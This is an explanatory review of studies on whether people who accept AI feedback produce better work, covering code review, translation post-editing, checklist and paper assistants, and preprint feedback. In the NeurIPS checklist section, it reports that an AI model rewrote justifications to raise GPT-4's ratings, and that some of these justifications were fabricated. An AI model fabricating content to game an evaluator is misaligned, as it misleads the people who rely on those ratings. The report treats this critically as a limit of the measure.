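At Atlassian, the company behind the project-tracking software Jira, an in-house AI reviewer running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet left over 54,000 comments in a year (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026, *RovoDev Code Reviewer*). A comment counted as resolved if the developer changed the commented lines in the next commit and fixed the issue. In the latest week studied, in July 2025, developers resolved 38.7% of AI comments and 44.45% of human ones.

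This measure is stricter than Beko's labels, and the gap between AI and human reviewers is much smaller than on GitHub. But Atlassian had selected the AI's comments for this result. Before the tool posted a comment, it applied a filter trained on more than 50,000 earlier comments and whether developers had resolved them. Like the filter that Lin and colleagues trained, it can block unpopular advice as well as wrong advice.

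A filter that learns from quick fixes could discard advice about design, and with it some of the most valuable suggestions. On a company page about related research, Atlassian reports that developers resolved between 36% and 43% of the tool's comments on readability, bugs and maintainability, but a smaller share of those on design. Renaming a variable takes a moment, while reorganising a program can take days and may have to wait for another pull request.

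Pull requests with AI comments took a median of 14.35 hours from opening to completion, compared with 20.73 hours for those without, a difference of 31%. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues did not assign the comments at random, so the two sets may have differed in other ways. To check, they compared the weekly medians for the year before the tool's wide release with those for the 24 weeks after it, and found a drop there too. This second comparison accounts for differences between individual pull requests, but not for other changes at the company around the same time.

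Beko and Atlassian may have had opposite results partly because they used their tools differently. Atlassian's tool left about 2.1 comments per pull request, fewer than Beko's, and Beko made authors label each comment.

People at Atlassian wrote an average of 2.87 comments on pull requests that had AI comments, compared with 4.45 on those that did not. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues interpret this as a lighter workload. However, in a test on 1,468 older pull requests, the AI produced a comment matching a human one in only 7% of them, so reviewers are unlikely to have written less mainly because the AI had already made their points. They may have had less to criticise after authors fixed other problems, or they may have checked less.

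The paper's eleven authors all list Atlassian as an affiliation. Atlassian released the tool to customers in October 2025 and promotes it with the paper's figures for speed and human comments. The company chose the measures and has an interest in the result, though that doesn't make the figures wrong. An outside team could test the explanations for the drop in human comments by checking whether reviewers missed more bugs.

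### Mozilla and Ubisoft let reviewers choose

In *Impact of LLM-based Review Comment Generation in Practice*, Olewicki, Da Silva and colleagues (2024) gave 59 reviewers a tool based on GPT-4o that suggested comments on code. The reviewers worked at the games company Ubisoft and at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and had the tool for five or six weeks. They could publish each suggested comment, edit it first or reject it, so an AI comment reached the code's author only if a reviewer approved it.

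Reviewers accepted 8.1% of the AI-written comments at Mozilla and 7.2% at Ubisoft. They described about another 15% at Mozilla and 21% at Ubisoft as useful tips for themselves or the developer, but not worth publishing. Mozilla's reviewers, who had to judge every comment, dismissed about a third as trivial and another third as incorrect.

Reviewers accepted about 18% of suggestions for refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. They accepted only about 5% of comments on how the program worked, although these made up at least 79% of all comments at each company. A reviewer can often judge a refactoring suggestion by reading the code, but may have to trace what the program does to check a claim about a bug. The AI may also have been wrong about bugs more often. The acceptance rates can't show which explanation is right.

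When an AI comment had passed this check, programmers at Ubisoft later revised the surrounding block of code about as often as they did for comments written by people (73.9% versus 73.2%). The AI figure comes from only 69 comments, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and the revisions were not necessarily responses to the comments. Mozilla had too few finished cases for a comparison.

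Ubisoft's reviewers published the accepted comments under their own names, so authors had little reason to treat them differently from comments the reviewers had written themselves. Reviewers rejected most of the AI's comments, and their authority may have made authors more likely to act on the rest. If the 69 comments were typical, only about 5% of the AI's suggestions at Ubisoft led to a later revision of nearby code.

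The check took a median of 43 seconds per review. Of the 37 reviewers who answered a survey, 24 said the tool slowed them down at least a little, but 11 said it had helped guide their review. One said the suggestions made them think more about the code, even though reviews took longer. An acceptance rate doesn't measure this kind of benefit, or any fault that a reviewer overlooks because the AI has drawn their attention elsewhere.

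### Reviewers who looked where the AI pointed

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested how an automated review affects what people notice. The 29 participants, nearly all working developers, reviewed short programs in Java or Python. The 12 programs contained 48 planted faults, ranging from duplicated code and misleading documentation to logic errors.

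Each developer did up to three reviews under different conditions. In one, they worked alone. In another, they started from a review by ChatGPT (GPT-4) and could keep, change or delete its comments. In the third, they started from a review that listed every planted fault. The researchers wrote this review themselves and had ChatGPT reword it, but told participants that it was generated automatically. The analysis covers 24 reviews in each condition.

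| Starting point | Issues in the final review (average) | Planted faults found (median) | Time (average) | Confidence out of 5 (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 7.7 | 50% | 42 minutes | 3.5 |
| ChatGPT's review | 11.8 | 50% | 56 minutes | 3.7 |
| Review listing every planted fault | 9.6 | 100% | 57 minutes | 3.8 |

Participants judged most of ChatGPT's points valid and kept 89% of them on average. Their final reviews were longer and reported more issues than those of people working alone, but not more of the planted faults.

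ChatGPT's reviews had identified 42% of the planted faults, and participants who started from those reviews added few that it had missed. Working alone, participants found half of the planted faults. If they had also found half of the faults ChatGPT missed, the combined total would have been about 70%. That estimate may be too high, because the faults ChatGPT missed may have been harder to find. But the lines people commented on also suggest that ChatGPT's reviews narrowed their attention. People working alone commented on 484 different lines of code in total, while those who started from ChatGPT's review commented on 371, mostly near places it had pointed out.

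Some of these omissions are serious. In one program, ChatGPT missed a bug that converted numbers to base 8 instead of base 16.

Two outside developers rated the severity of the issues from 1 to 3, where 3 meant that the author had to fix the problem before the code could be merged. The planted faults averaged 2.2, other issues that people found on their own averaged 1.8, and other issues that ChatGPT raised averaged 1.6. Tufano and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT helped reviewers report more low-severity faults but no more high-severity ones. However, they count the planted faults as high-severity, and many of those were problems of structure or documentation. The two raters also agreed only modestly.

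The AI did not save time either. Reviews that started from ChatGPT's comments took 14 minutes longer on average, although the difference was not statistically significant. Even reviewers given a list of every planted fault saved no time, because they still had to read each comment and check it against the code. Neither kind of automated review made reviewers significantly more confident.

The experiment included so few reviews that it could have missed important effects. Its statistical model is compatible with ChatGPT having halved or doubled a reviewer's odds of finding a given planted fault. The programs were also short, and participants did not use the tool over an extended period. The 2024 results come from an early generation of AI reviewers, and a newer model might find more of the serious faults. But a better list of faults could also make people less inclined to look for others.

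Participants revised a review but did not change the code, so the experiment can't show whether the programs would have improved. A longer list of minor faults might even have made the programs worse if programmers had spent their time on those faults and missed the serious bugs.

Tufano and colleagues recommend showing reviewers the AI's review only after they have finished their own. Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, tried another way to avoid narrowing reviewers' attention, with ten participants at WirelessCar, a Swedish software company. One version of their tool gave the AI's summary and concerns at the start, and the other responded only when the reviewer asked a question. Participants generally preferred to get the AI's comments first, especially for large or unfamiliar changes, where they would also find it hardest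 to notice what the AI had missed.

### Defects that reach users

No published report on a deployment from 2026 appears to show whether fewer defects reach users when developers revise their code after AI comments. The closest studies measure opinions, count problems in code that nobody revised, or replay old failures.

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Almost all (93%) had seen an AI review bot comment on pull requests they were reviewing. Of those asked about the effects of AI, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it had made them worse. Another group answered a question about the period since colleagues had begun writing code with AI, which brought more and larger pull requests. Of this group, 47% said it had become more common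 for them to review less thoroughly than they wanted, and 19% said it had become less common. AI may well improve each review while the growing amount of code leaves reviewers less time for it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examines a company that ordered its developers to double their output with AI. The study measures quality partly by reverts, in which developers undo a change after merging it. This measure misses defects and incidents, a limitation noted in the paper. A bug can harm users for months before anyone reverts the change, and developers can fix it with new code instead of reverting the change at all.

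*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) does report incidents, meaning failures in the company's running systems. It describes a system that has reviewed more than 535,000 code changes and can approve them without a human reviewer. The changes it reviewed caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. However, the system accepts only changes that look safe, partly according to a model trained to predict incidents. In one example of how this model works, flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The remaining 90% would then have about one-thirteenth the incident rate of the flagged group, before any AI review. The more important limitation is that the one-fiftieth figure concerns automatic approval, not people revising their code in response to a critique.

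Meta has also run a large randomised trial of code review, covering more than 15,000 high-risk changes. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues tested an extra human reviewer together with a warning to authors who tried to merge without dealing with the risk. The share of changes whose final version was no longer high-risk rose by 9.56%, while reviewing time rose by 0.45%. The trial measured risk as predicted by a model and did not count incidents. The same design could test AI comments if the company followed the changes until it knew which ones had failed.

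OpenAI's *Datadog uses Codex for system-level code review* (2026) presents the monitoring company Datadog's use of an OpenAI reviewer as a way to prevent incidents. According to *AI Code Review at Scale*, Datadog ran the reviewer on code behind past incidents, and its engineers judged that the comments would have made a difference in more than ten cases, or about 22% of those examined. This result is more relevant to users than a count of resolved comments. But the engineers knew the code had led to incidents, and a developer seeing the same comment beforehand might have dismissed it. Testing the reviewer on code that failed also provides little evidence of how many false alarms developers would face on code that worked.

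Companies can't fill this gap by asking whether the comments are useful, because developers could act on every useful comment from a tool and still release most of the bugs. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) tested Google's Gemini Code Assist on code with known defects. Of the tool's comments, 78.0% were useful, but it detected only 8.1% of the defects.

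## Professional translators and scientific authors

Professional translators often start from a machine translation and correct it, which is called post-editing. Some tools highlight words that a model flags as possibly wrong. A highlight gives less information than a code review comment, because it marks a place without giving a reason or a correction. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested highlights with working translators. Translators who saw highlights fixed more of the serious errors planted in the text, but their translations were not consistently better overall.

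### Highlights from models and from people

The main task involved 24 freelance translators, 12 working from English into Italian and 12 into Dutch. They post-edited social media posts and biomedical abstracts that NLLB, an open translation model, had translated. The researchers first measured everyone's speed on a warm-up task, then spread fast and slow translators evenly over four conditions, with three people per condition in each language:

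- no highlights
- human highlights, on words that at least two of three other professionals had changed in the same text
- highlights from XCOMET, a model trained on translation errors that people had marked
- highlights on words where NLLB itself was uncertain

The human highlights give a rough estimate of how much translators could gain from a better model. If translators do much better with human highlights than with model highlights, more accurate models are worth building. If the results are about equal, something other than accuracy is probably limiting the tools. The estimate is rough because professionals sometimes change wording as a matter of taste, and the human highlights missed about a third of the planted errors.

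### More editing without fewer errors

Other professionals checked a random sample of 148 passages and marked the remaining errors. The counts below are averages per translator, with major and minor errors combined.

| Highlights | Italian text changed | Errors left in Italian | Dutch text changed | Errors left in Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited machine translation | – | 150 | – | 134 |
| None | 5% | 98 | 14% | 101 |
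| Human | 12% | 44 | 10% | 120 |
| XCOMET | 16% | 99 | 9% | 134 |
| NLLB's uncertainty | 13% | 119 | 11% | 84 |

Translators into Italian changed more than twice as much text when they had any highlights. Those with human highlights left fewer than half as many errors as those without highlights, but those with the models' highlights edited just as much and still left at least as many errors as those without. Counting only edits would have made all three kinds of highlight look effective.

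In Dutch, translators with highlights changed less text than those without, and human highlights were associated with more errors. Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural differences may explain why the results differed so much between the two languages. Individual habits could also explain it, since the groups were small enough for one unusually thorough translator to reverse a result. Of the three Dutch translators without highlights, one changed 7% of the text in the social media posts and another changed 32%.

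The checkers also scored each passage from 0 to 100. Post-editing raised these scores in every condition, with little difference between them.

No kind of highlight made translators consistently faster. All the translators later edited similar texts without highlights, so each person's speed could be compared across the two sets of texts. Of those who had used highlights, two-thirds were slower with them on biomedical abstracts, and two-thirds were faster with them on social media posts. The paper states that highlights sped up editing into Italian, but the coefficients in its statistical model indicate longer editing times.

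### What translators would have changed anyway

Translators changed between 20% and 37% of the highlighted characters, depending on the language and the kind of highlight. By this measure, correcting the ending of a long word is only a small change. Translators were at least twice as likely to change highlighted text as the rest. But a good highlight marks a real error, which a professional might have fixed anyway.

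To see how many edits the highlights caused, the researchers checked how often translators who had never seen them changed the same text. The ICLR trial lacked this check. In Italian, translators changed 37% of the text under human highlights when they could see them and 18% when they couldn't, so about half of the changes would have happened anyway. In Dutch, the figures were 26% and 28%, which means the highlights produced no extra changes in the places they marked.

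The Dutch translators did differ in how much they changed the rest of the text. Those who saw highlights changed 6% to 8% of the text outside the highlights, while those who didn't changed 11% to 12% of the same text. This looks like the narrowed attention that Tufano and colleagues found among code reviewers, although one heavy editor in the group without highlights may account for much of the difference.

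The planted errors give a cleaner measure because everyone agrees they needed fixing. The researchers put 13 into each language version by, for example, removing a "not" or swapping two numbers. Translators fixed 44% of them without highlights, 60% with either model's highlights and 63% with human highlights. The highlights based on NLLB's uncertainty marked every planted error, yet the experienced translators who saw them left 40% of these errors in place.

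Some of the benefit came from fixing errors that were not highlighted. One passage contained two wrong acronyms, and none of the six translators without highlights fixed either. The six with human highlights made seven of twelve possible fixes, although the highlights covered only one of the acronyms, and only in Dutch. At least four of the seven fixes were therefore to errors without highlights. A highlight may have made translators read the surrounding text more carefully, or these translators may have been more careful anyway.

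Most translators said the highlights had not influenced their editing or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. One called them "more of an eye distraction". The human highlights were no more popular than the models'. The translators may well have underestimated how much the highlights helped, since they fixed more planted errors with them than without.

### Adding a reason or a correction

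QE4PE's highlights don't offer corrections, so the study can't show whether translators would copy a bad correction, as many of Liu and Yu's students did. It also can't distinguish a translator who disagreed with a highlight from one who looked at the marked words and didn't see the problem. Sarti and colleagues propose combining highlights with suggested edits.

*CHORUS* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that comes closer to a written critique. Seven AI agents each suggest edits for one kind of problem, such as accuracy, terminology or style, so the translator knows what each suggestion is meant to fix. Thirty licensed English–Chinese translators finished 33.8% faster with it than with an ordinary chatbot, and their translations scored higher on automatic measures.

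The experiment doesn't show how much better the translations were than unaided work, because the comparison was with a chatbot. Automatic scores can also miss an editor's improvements. In QE4PE, XCOMET scores showed no improvement in the biomedical texts after post-editing, while human checkers found large improvements.

There is otherwise little evidence on written explanations of translation errors. *TranslationCorrect* (2025) presents a tool that shows predicted errors to post-editors, but the participants in its user study were student volunteers. The post-editors in *Hindsight Quality Prediction Experiments in Multi-Candidate Human-Post-Edited Machine Translation* (2026) saw only a quality score for each of several candidate translations, and they often ignored the scores when choosing which one to edit.

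### A checklist assistant at NeurIPS 2024

Scientists revising their own papers know the work better than any critic, which should help them recognise bad advice. The NeurIPS conference requires authors to complete a 15-question checklist, which asks, for example, whether the paper reports error bars and states the assumptions behind its proofs. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable and justify each answer. In 2024, authors could volunteer to have GPT-4 compare their answers with the paper and suggest improvements.

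*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) reports on 234 submissions to the assistant, covering 184 papers. GPT-4 rated every submission as needing improvement on at least 8 of the 15 checklist questions, and more than half as needing it on 12 or more, so an author could hardly use the ratings to decide what was urgent.

Of the 63 authors who answered surveys before and after using the assistant, 70% said the feedback would lead them to modify their paper, though their specific plans were more modest. Thirty-five survey replies described a change. The most common, in 14 replies, was to write fuller justifications in the checklist, and six replies mentioned adding details about experiments, data or computing.

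Authors submitted the same paper twice in 40 cases, which let the researchers observe some actual changes. In 39 of these cases, the authors had changed at least one justification, and in 22 at least one answer. Over half of the rewritten justifications were at least twice as long as before. The researchers measured changes to the checklist but not to the papers themselves. Authors who submitted twice were probably also keener than the rest.

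A longer justification may tell reviewers where to find something, or it may just be padding that raises the assistant's rating. When Goldberg and colleagues had an AI model rewrite justifications to get better ratings, GPT-4 rated them significantly higher, even though some of the new justifications were fabricated. Better ratings on a second submission are therefore weak evidence that the paper improved.

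Fifty-two survey replies described problems with the feedback. The most common complaints were that it was inaccurate (20) or too strict (14). Many authors said GPT-4's feedback included requests for things that were already in the paper. In one case, the feedback treated a thought experiment as a real one and included a request for details of the experimental setup. Five authors found the advice useful but had no room to follow it under the page limit.

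### Google's feedback before submission

Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) has since given AI feedback to far more authors. It first ran for STOC 2026, a theoretical computer science conference, in November 2025, then for ICML 2026 in January. Only the authors saw the feedback, and they received it before the submission deadline.

*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool, PAT, in which one AI agent divides a paper into parts, others check each part in depth, and a final one merges their reports and searches the web for signs of invented sources. PAT found 26 of the 29 known mathematical errors in a set of 26 published papers, while a single request to the same model found 16. The test did not measure how often PAT reported errors that weren't there.

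The paper gives these results from surveys of authors:

| Authors' answers | STOC (124 replies) | ICML (733 replies) |
|---|---|---|
| Would use PAT again | 97% | 92.1% |
| Feedback very or mostly helpful | 92.7% | 90.7% |
| Feedback mostly or entirely factual | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Found a theory gap that took over an hour to fix | 11.6% | 35.4% |
| Ran new experiments because of the feedback | Not reported | 31% |

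The last two rows are more informative than the first two because they concern specific actions. They are still self-reported, and nobody compared the drafts with the submitted papers. Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues state in *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* that the 35.4% refers only to authors whose papers contained theory and the 31% only to authors with experimental results.

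The retrospective also reports 869 replies, with 73.3% rating the feedback very or mostly helpful, well below the 90.7% in the later paper. Neither source explains the difference. PAT had commented on about 4,500 ICML papers, so most authors' experience is unknown. Even if all 869 replies came from authors with experiments, 31% of them would be about 270 papers, or 6% of the total.

Individual accounts are in some ways more convincing, because authors have little reason to invent a serious mistake in their own work. One STOC author wrote that PAT had found a simple bug that "evaded us for months", and that fixing it meant changing or adding seven or eight pages. These accounts show that AI feedback can lead to important corrections, but not how often it does, because Google chose which ones to publish.

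More than a third of authors at each conference did not rate the feedback as mostly factual, yet over 90% found it helpful. In *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists*, Cohen-Addad and Woodruff (2025) write that the STOC authors, as experts, could readily tell useful comments from false ones. This is plausible, since an author can check a claimed error against the proof. But a survey can't measure how many correct comments authors dismissed, because those authors would think they were right to dismiss them.

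PAT became available to NeurIPS authors in spring 2026. Deisenroth, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Supports Authors with Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT)*, warned authors that it might flag correct statements as errors, but said that even a comment they disagreed with could show them where a reviewer might need more justification. By September, ICLR authors could use it too. Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, in *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*, wrote that 54.4% of NeurIPS respondents reported "an improvement in performance", but did not say whose performance improved or how it was measured.

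Other work has not examined revisions either. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (Wu, 2026) measured how much AI comments on 20 computer architecture papers overlapped with human reviewers' comments, but not whether authors improved their drafts. Since November 2025, authors on the biology preprint server bioRxiv have been able to send their papers to an AI review tool called q.e.d. The Scientist's *q.e.d* reports a plan to track how researchers improve their work after using the tool, which could eventually provide the missing evidence.

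### Unrequested feedback on 31,020 preprints

*Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial covering 31,020 papers posted on the preprint server arXiv in the first half of 2024. For half of the papers, the researchers emailed the authors a private link to AI feedback, which included a review, alternative titles and a grammar check. They did not contact the other authors. They then counted the new versions that authors posted within a month.

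Authors posted an average of 0.044 new versions per paper in the feedback group and 0.039 in the control group. This 12.55% increase amounts to only one extra revision for every 200 papers, or fewer than 80 across the feedback group. This intention-to-treat figure includes authors who never opened the email. The feedback also arrived between one and five months after the paper went online, when many authors had presumably moved on to other work. Some may have revised a version for a journal without posting it.

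The effect was statistically significant for authors outside English-dominant countries and for those with shorter careers or fewer highly cited papers, but not for more established authors. This may mean AI feedback helps most where other feedback is scarce. It could also mean that these authors were less able to recognise poor advice, or had more time to revise.

Wang and colleagues write that the feedback "prompted substantive revisions". Their comparison of old and new versions only weakly supports this, because they describe the increase in substantive changes as exploratory and directional. Nobody graded the new versions. The control group received no email, so a reminder that the paper existed might have prompted some of the revisions. The researchers reply that authors who got feedback used more AI in their later papers, which suggests that they engaged with the feedback. But the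 email may only have made them curious about AI tools.

### Newsrooms and Wikipedia

There is even less evidence on copy-editors and newsrooms. The news video creators mentioned earlier were working from AI-written text, not revising their own work after a critique.

Before a contributor publishes an edit to Wikipedia, a feature called Reference Check prompts them to cite a source if they have added new text without one. *Reference Check AB Test Analysis* reports that contributors who saw the prompt were 2.2 times more likely to publish an addition that cited a source and that nobody undid within 48 hours. Much of this is unsurprising, because the prompt asks for a source and the measure counts sources. The share of additions undone by other editors also fell by 8.6%, which is a better sign of quality. But a simple rule can detect a missing citation, so the result is better evidence for well-timed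 prompts than for AI critiques.

Another feature, Tone Check, is closer to AI feedback. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, the public task tracker for Wikipedia's software, it uses a machine learning model to identify promotional and other non-neutral wording. In early results, contributors completed 66.7% of the edits on which they saw the check, compared with 68.3% of similar edits in a control group. The check therefore did not drive many people away, but these figures don't measure whether the wording became more neutral.

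The planned full test also measures how often contributors decline to revise and mark the check as irrelevant, with a high rate taken as a sign of false alarms. But someone who has just written a paragraph praising their own employer might mark a sound warning as irrelevant.

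## Uptake rate and quality gain compared across the cases

Uptake rates in the nine cases range from 0.1% to 73.8%. The table below gives one main result from each case, what the researchers counted, and how they judged the revised work.

| Case | What counted as uptake | Share of | Rate | Quality measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German school essays (Meyer and colleagues) | No count of comments followed | – | – | Automated essay score | d = 0.19 over revising without feedback |
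| Research abstracts in southern China | Change matching the comment, in full or in part | AI comments that called for action | 59.9% | None that separates AI from teacher comments | – |
| Michigan economics essays (Lu and colleagues) | TA used the AI's draft comment | Comments that TAs sent | 51.3% | Automated rubric score | About 5 points above human-only feedback |
| RiPPLE (Alsaiari and colleagues) | An edit after AI comments or help | Resources created | 14.1% (fixed), 0.1% (optional), 26.2% (staged) | Classmates' ratings out of 5 | 4.19, 4.24 and 4.33 |
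| Flawed suggestions (*Think Before You Accept*) | Click to accept | Suggestions shown | 73% (63.5% with reasons) | None | – |
| ICLR reviews (Thakkar and colleagues) | Edit matching the suggestion | Suggestions sent | 17.5% | Blind choice between versions | Revision preferred in 89% of 100 reviews with high uptake |
| GitHub (Zhong and colleagues) | Merged code resembled the suggestion | AI code suggestions | 16.6% | Code measurements | More added complexity than after human suggestions |
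| Beko (Cihan and colleagues) | Developer chose the label "resolved" | Comments on merged pull requests | 73.8% | Survey of 22 developers | 64% saw a minor improvement |
| Translation (Sarti and colleagues) | Highlighted characters changed | Highlighted characters | 20–37% | Planted errors fixed | 60–63% with highlights, 44% without |

Beko's tool has the highest uptake rate, just ahead of an experiment in which half of the suggestions were deliberately flawed, and the AI reviewers on GitHub are near the bottom. But these rates are hard to compare because Beko's counts feedback labeled "resolved", which took only a click, while GitHub's counts only suggestions that remained in the merged code.

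The choice of denominator can also change a rate greatly. The 51.3% at Michigan is the share of sent comments that came from the AI. The AI drafted a comment for each of the 24,853 rubric items that TAs evaluated, and the TAs used 3,141 of those drafts, or 12.6%. Many of the unused drafts were praise for items the student had already met. Both percentages describe the TAs' choices, not the students'. On GitHub, the count covers only comments with replacement code. In a sample of comments by the AI reviewer Cursor, 86.4% pointed out a weakness without proposing an improvement, so this measure would exclude most of Cursor's comments.

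The rates include some changes that people would have made anyway. Reviewers at ICLR updated 9.4% of reviews that had received no feedback, and Italian translators changed 18% of the text that human highlights marked, without having seen those highlights. Rates can also change over time. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, says students in Meyer's research may have engaged with AI feedback because it was new and might soon tire of it.

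The quality results are also hard to compare. Only the translation study has both an uptake rate and a comparison with people who revised without help, and it had only three translators per condition in each language. The nine cases therefore can't show whether higher uptake goes with larger quality gains.

RiPPLE at least used the same quality scale for all three workflows. Students' confidence in their own work was highest for the staged process (4.20 out of 5), followed by fixed comments (4.13) and the optional assistant (4.03), which is the same order as uptake. But classmates rated work from the optional-assistant semester higher than work from the fixed-comments semester. This is weak evidence about the workflows, because the students differed between semesters and only 31% of resources in the optional-assistant semester have a confidence rating. It does show that workflows can rank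 in the same order on uptake and confidence but in a different order on quality.

### The value of a suggestion

A simple formula shows why a higher uptake rate need not mean a better revision:

**Expected gain per suggestion = (share sound × adoption rate × benefit) − (share flawed × adoption rate × harm)**

Each half of the formula has its own adoption rate, because people may accept sound and flawed suggestions at different rates. The uptake rate uses the same shares and adoption rates but adds the two halves together:

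**Uptake rate = (share sound × adoption rate) + (share flawed × adoption rate)**

Adopting a flawed suggestion therefore raises uptake by as much as adopting a sound one, while it lowers the expected gain.

Suppose four of eight suggestions are sound and four are flawed. Adopting a sound one improves the work by one point, and adopting a flawed one worsens it by one. Someone who accepts all eight has an uptake rate of 100% but gains no more than someone who rejects them all. Someone with an uptake rate of 50% could gain four points by accepting only the sound suggestions or lose four by accepting only the flawed ones.

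The students in *Think Before You Accept* fell between these extremes. When they didn't have to give reasons, they accepted 81% of sound suggestions and 65% of flawed ones, so the expected value of the eight suggestions was 4 × 0.81 − 4 × 0.65, or 0.64 points. When they had to give reasons, the rates were 86% and 41%, and the expected value was 1.80 points. The second half of the table below applies the same acceptance rates to a critic that is wrong only one time in ten.

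| Share of suggestions flawed | Reasons required | Uptake rate | Value of eight suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | No | 73% | 0.64 |
| 50% | Yes | 63.5% | 1.80 |
| 10% | No | 79.4% | 5.31 |
| 10% | Yes | 81.5% | 5.86 |

When half of the suggestions are flawed, asking for reasons nearly triples their value but lowers uptake by 9.5 percentage points, so someone judging the two designs by uptake would choose the worse one. When one in ten is flawed, asking for reasons raises both uptake and value. At these acceptance rates, it starts to lower uptake once about 17% of suggestions are flawed.

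That figure depends on the small rise in acceptance of sound suggestions, which may be due to chance. If reasons don't affect how often students accept sound suggestions, then reasons lower overall uptake whatever the share of flawed suggestions. If one in ten suggestions were flawed, uptake would fall from 79.4% to 77.0%, but the value would still rise from 5.31 to 5.50. The calculation also assumes that students would accept the same share of flawed suggestions if these were rarer, which nobody has tested here.

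Treating the harm from a flawed suggestion as equal to the benefit from a sound one is only for illustration. If half of the eight suggestions are flawed and no reasons are required, together they do more harm than good once the harm from a flawed one exceeds about 1.25 times the benefit from a sound one. If reasons are required, the threshold rises to about 2.1 times.

### What the formula leaves out

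The formula adds up suggestions as if each had a fixed value, but a suggestion's value can depend on which others the writer adopts. Suppose one comment advises Ana to cut the paragraph about night-time study from her letter, and another advises her to back up that paragraph's main claim with a survey figure. Either change could improve the letter, but if she makes both, the hour she spent finding the figure is wasted. Flawed suggestions can also combine, as when a student adopts an invented theory and then redesigns the analysis to test it.

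People also sometimes adopt only part of a suggestion. Ana might write "surveys show that most students study at night" without looking for a survey. Her letter would then claim evidence she doesn't have, which may make it worse than if she had ignored the advice. A formula that assigns a single benefit to each sound suggestion can't represent this.

The formula also doesn't count the benefit when a rejected comment leads to a different fix, as often happened on GitHub. On the other hand, it leaves out the time people spend reading comments they reject.

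Researchers could extend the formula to cover some of this by grading the whole revision instead of adding up separate suggestions, but then they would no longer need the uptake rate to calculate the gain.

### The case for counting uptake

Uptake takes less work to measure than quality gain. Zhong and colleagues could trace 113,684 code suggestions with a program, while the expert who checked the essay scores at Michigan needed more than 13 hours for 60 essays. Uptake can also be measured as soon as the person has finished revising, whereas a bug may take months to appear.

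The best argument for using uptake rate to measure the quality of feedback is that it draws on the judgement of someone who knows the work. A developer knows why the code looks as it does, and an author knows what a proof was meant to show. An outside grader has to reconstruct this and may get it wrong. If revisers tend to adopt good comments and ignore bad ones, their decisions provide information about the comments' quality that would otherwise be hard to collect.

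Research on feedback between students gives this argument some support. Peerceptiv's *New Research from Dr. Schunn* presents a study of almost 2,000 comments that 107 students in a US secondary school writing course received from classmates. Students were much more likely to implement better comments, even after controlling for other features of the comments. The researchers judged quality by whether a comment identified a real problem and could improve the essay, so their ratings did not depend on whether students implemented it.

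Students were also more likely to follow advice when several classmates gave it. This may be sensible, because classmates who independently notice the same fault are probably right. Five comments from the same AI model could be just as persuasive, but they are much weaker confirmation because the model may be repeating a mistake.

Implementing a comment does not always improve the text. Patchan, Schunn and Correnti (2016) coded implementation and improvement separately for more than 7,500 comments from 351 student reviewers to 189 authors. They also recorded whether each comment concerned low-level prose such as grammar, high-level prose such as clarity and organisation, or the substance of the text. Lu and colleagues, who build on this research, write that comments that describe a problem or offer a solution strongly predict revision, while comments on high-level prose or substance are more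 likely to improve the quality of the text.

How a comment makes people feel may also affect uptake. Nelson and Schunn (2009) separated cognitive features of feedback, such as specificity and explanations, from affective language, such as praise, and treated them as psychologically different influences on whether a writer implements a comment. If pleasant wording makes people more willing to revise, it can raise uptake without improving the advice.

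It is uncertain how well findings about classmates' feedback apply to AI feedback. Wu and Schunn note that students generally worry about their peers' competence, so they may examine a classmate's advice more carefully than a fluent, detailed comment from a machine. The Twente experiment, *Generative AI offers more, but students revise less*, is another reason for caution, because its AI feedback was rated better than a teacher's but did not lead to significantly greater gains.

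The argument from the reviser's knowledge also depends on revisers using that knowledge. In *Think Before You Accept*, the students who accepted all eight suggestions without having to give reasons took a median of 53 seconds to decide, less than seven seconds per suggestion. The drafts alone averaged about 360 words. These students' clicks are very weak evidence of which suggestions were sound. Researchers get much better evidence from developers who explain why they are rejecting a comment, or from authors who check a claimed error against their proof.

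Uptake rate is therefore the best guide to quality gain when the reviser is competent, the advice is easy to check, and accepting it takes some thought. It is least useful for beginners using one-click tools, and beginners may also be the most likely to use them.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

Researchers who study AI advice on decisions have long had to distinguish following advice from following good advice. Their answer, as *Think Before You Accept* summarizes it, is that reliance is appropriate when people accept correct AI output and reject incorrect output. Schemmer and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into two measures, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the formulas. Participants first make their own judgement, then see the AI's advice and judge again.

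- **Relative AI reliance** covers cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of these in which the person's final answer was right.
- **Relative self-reliance** covers cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share of these in which the person's final answer was still right.

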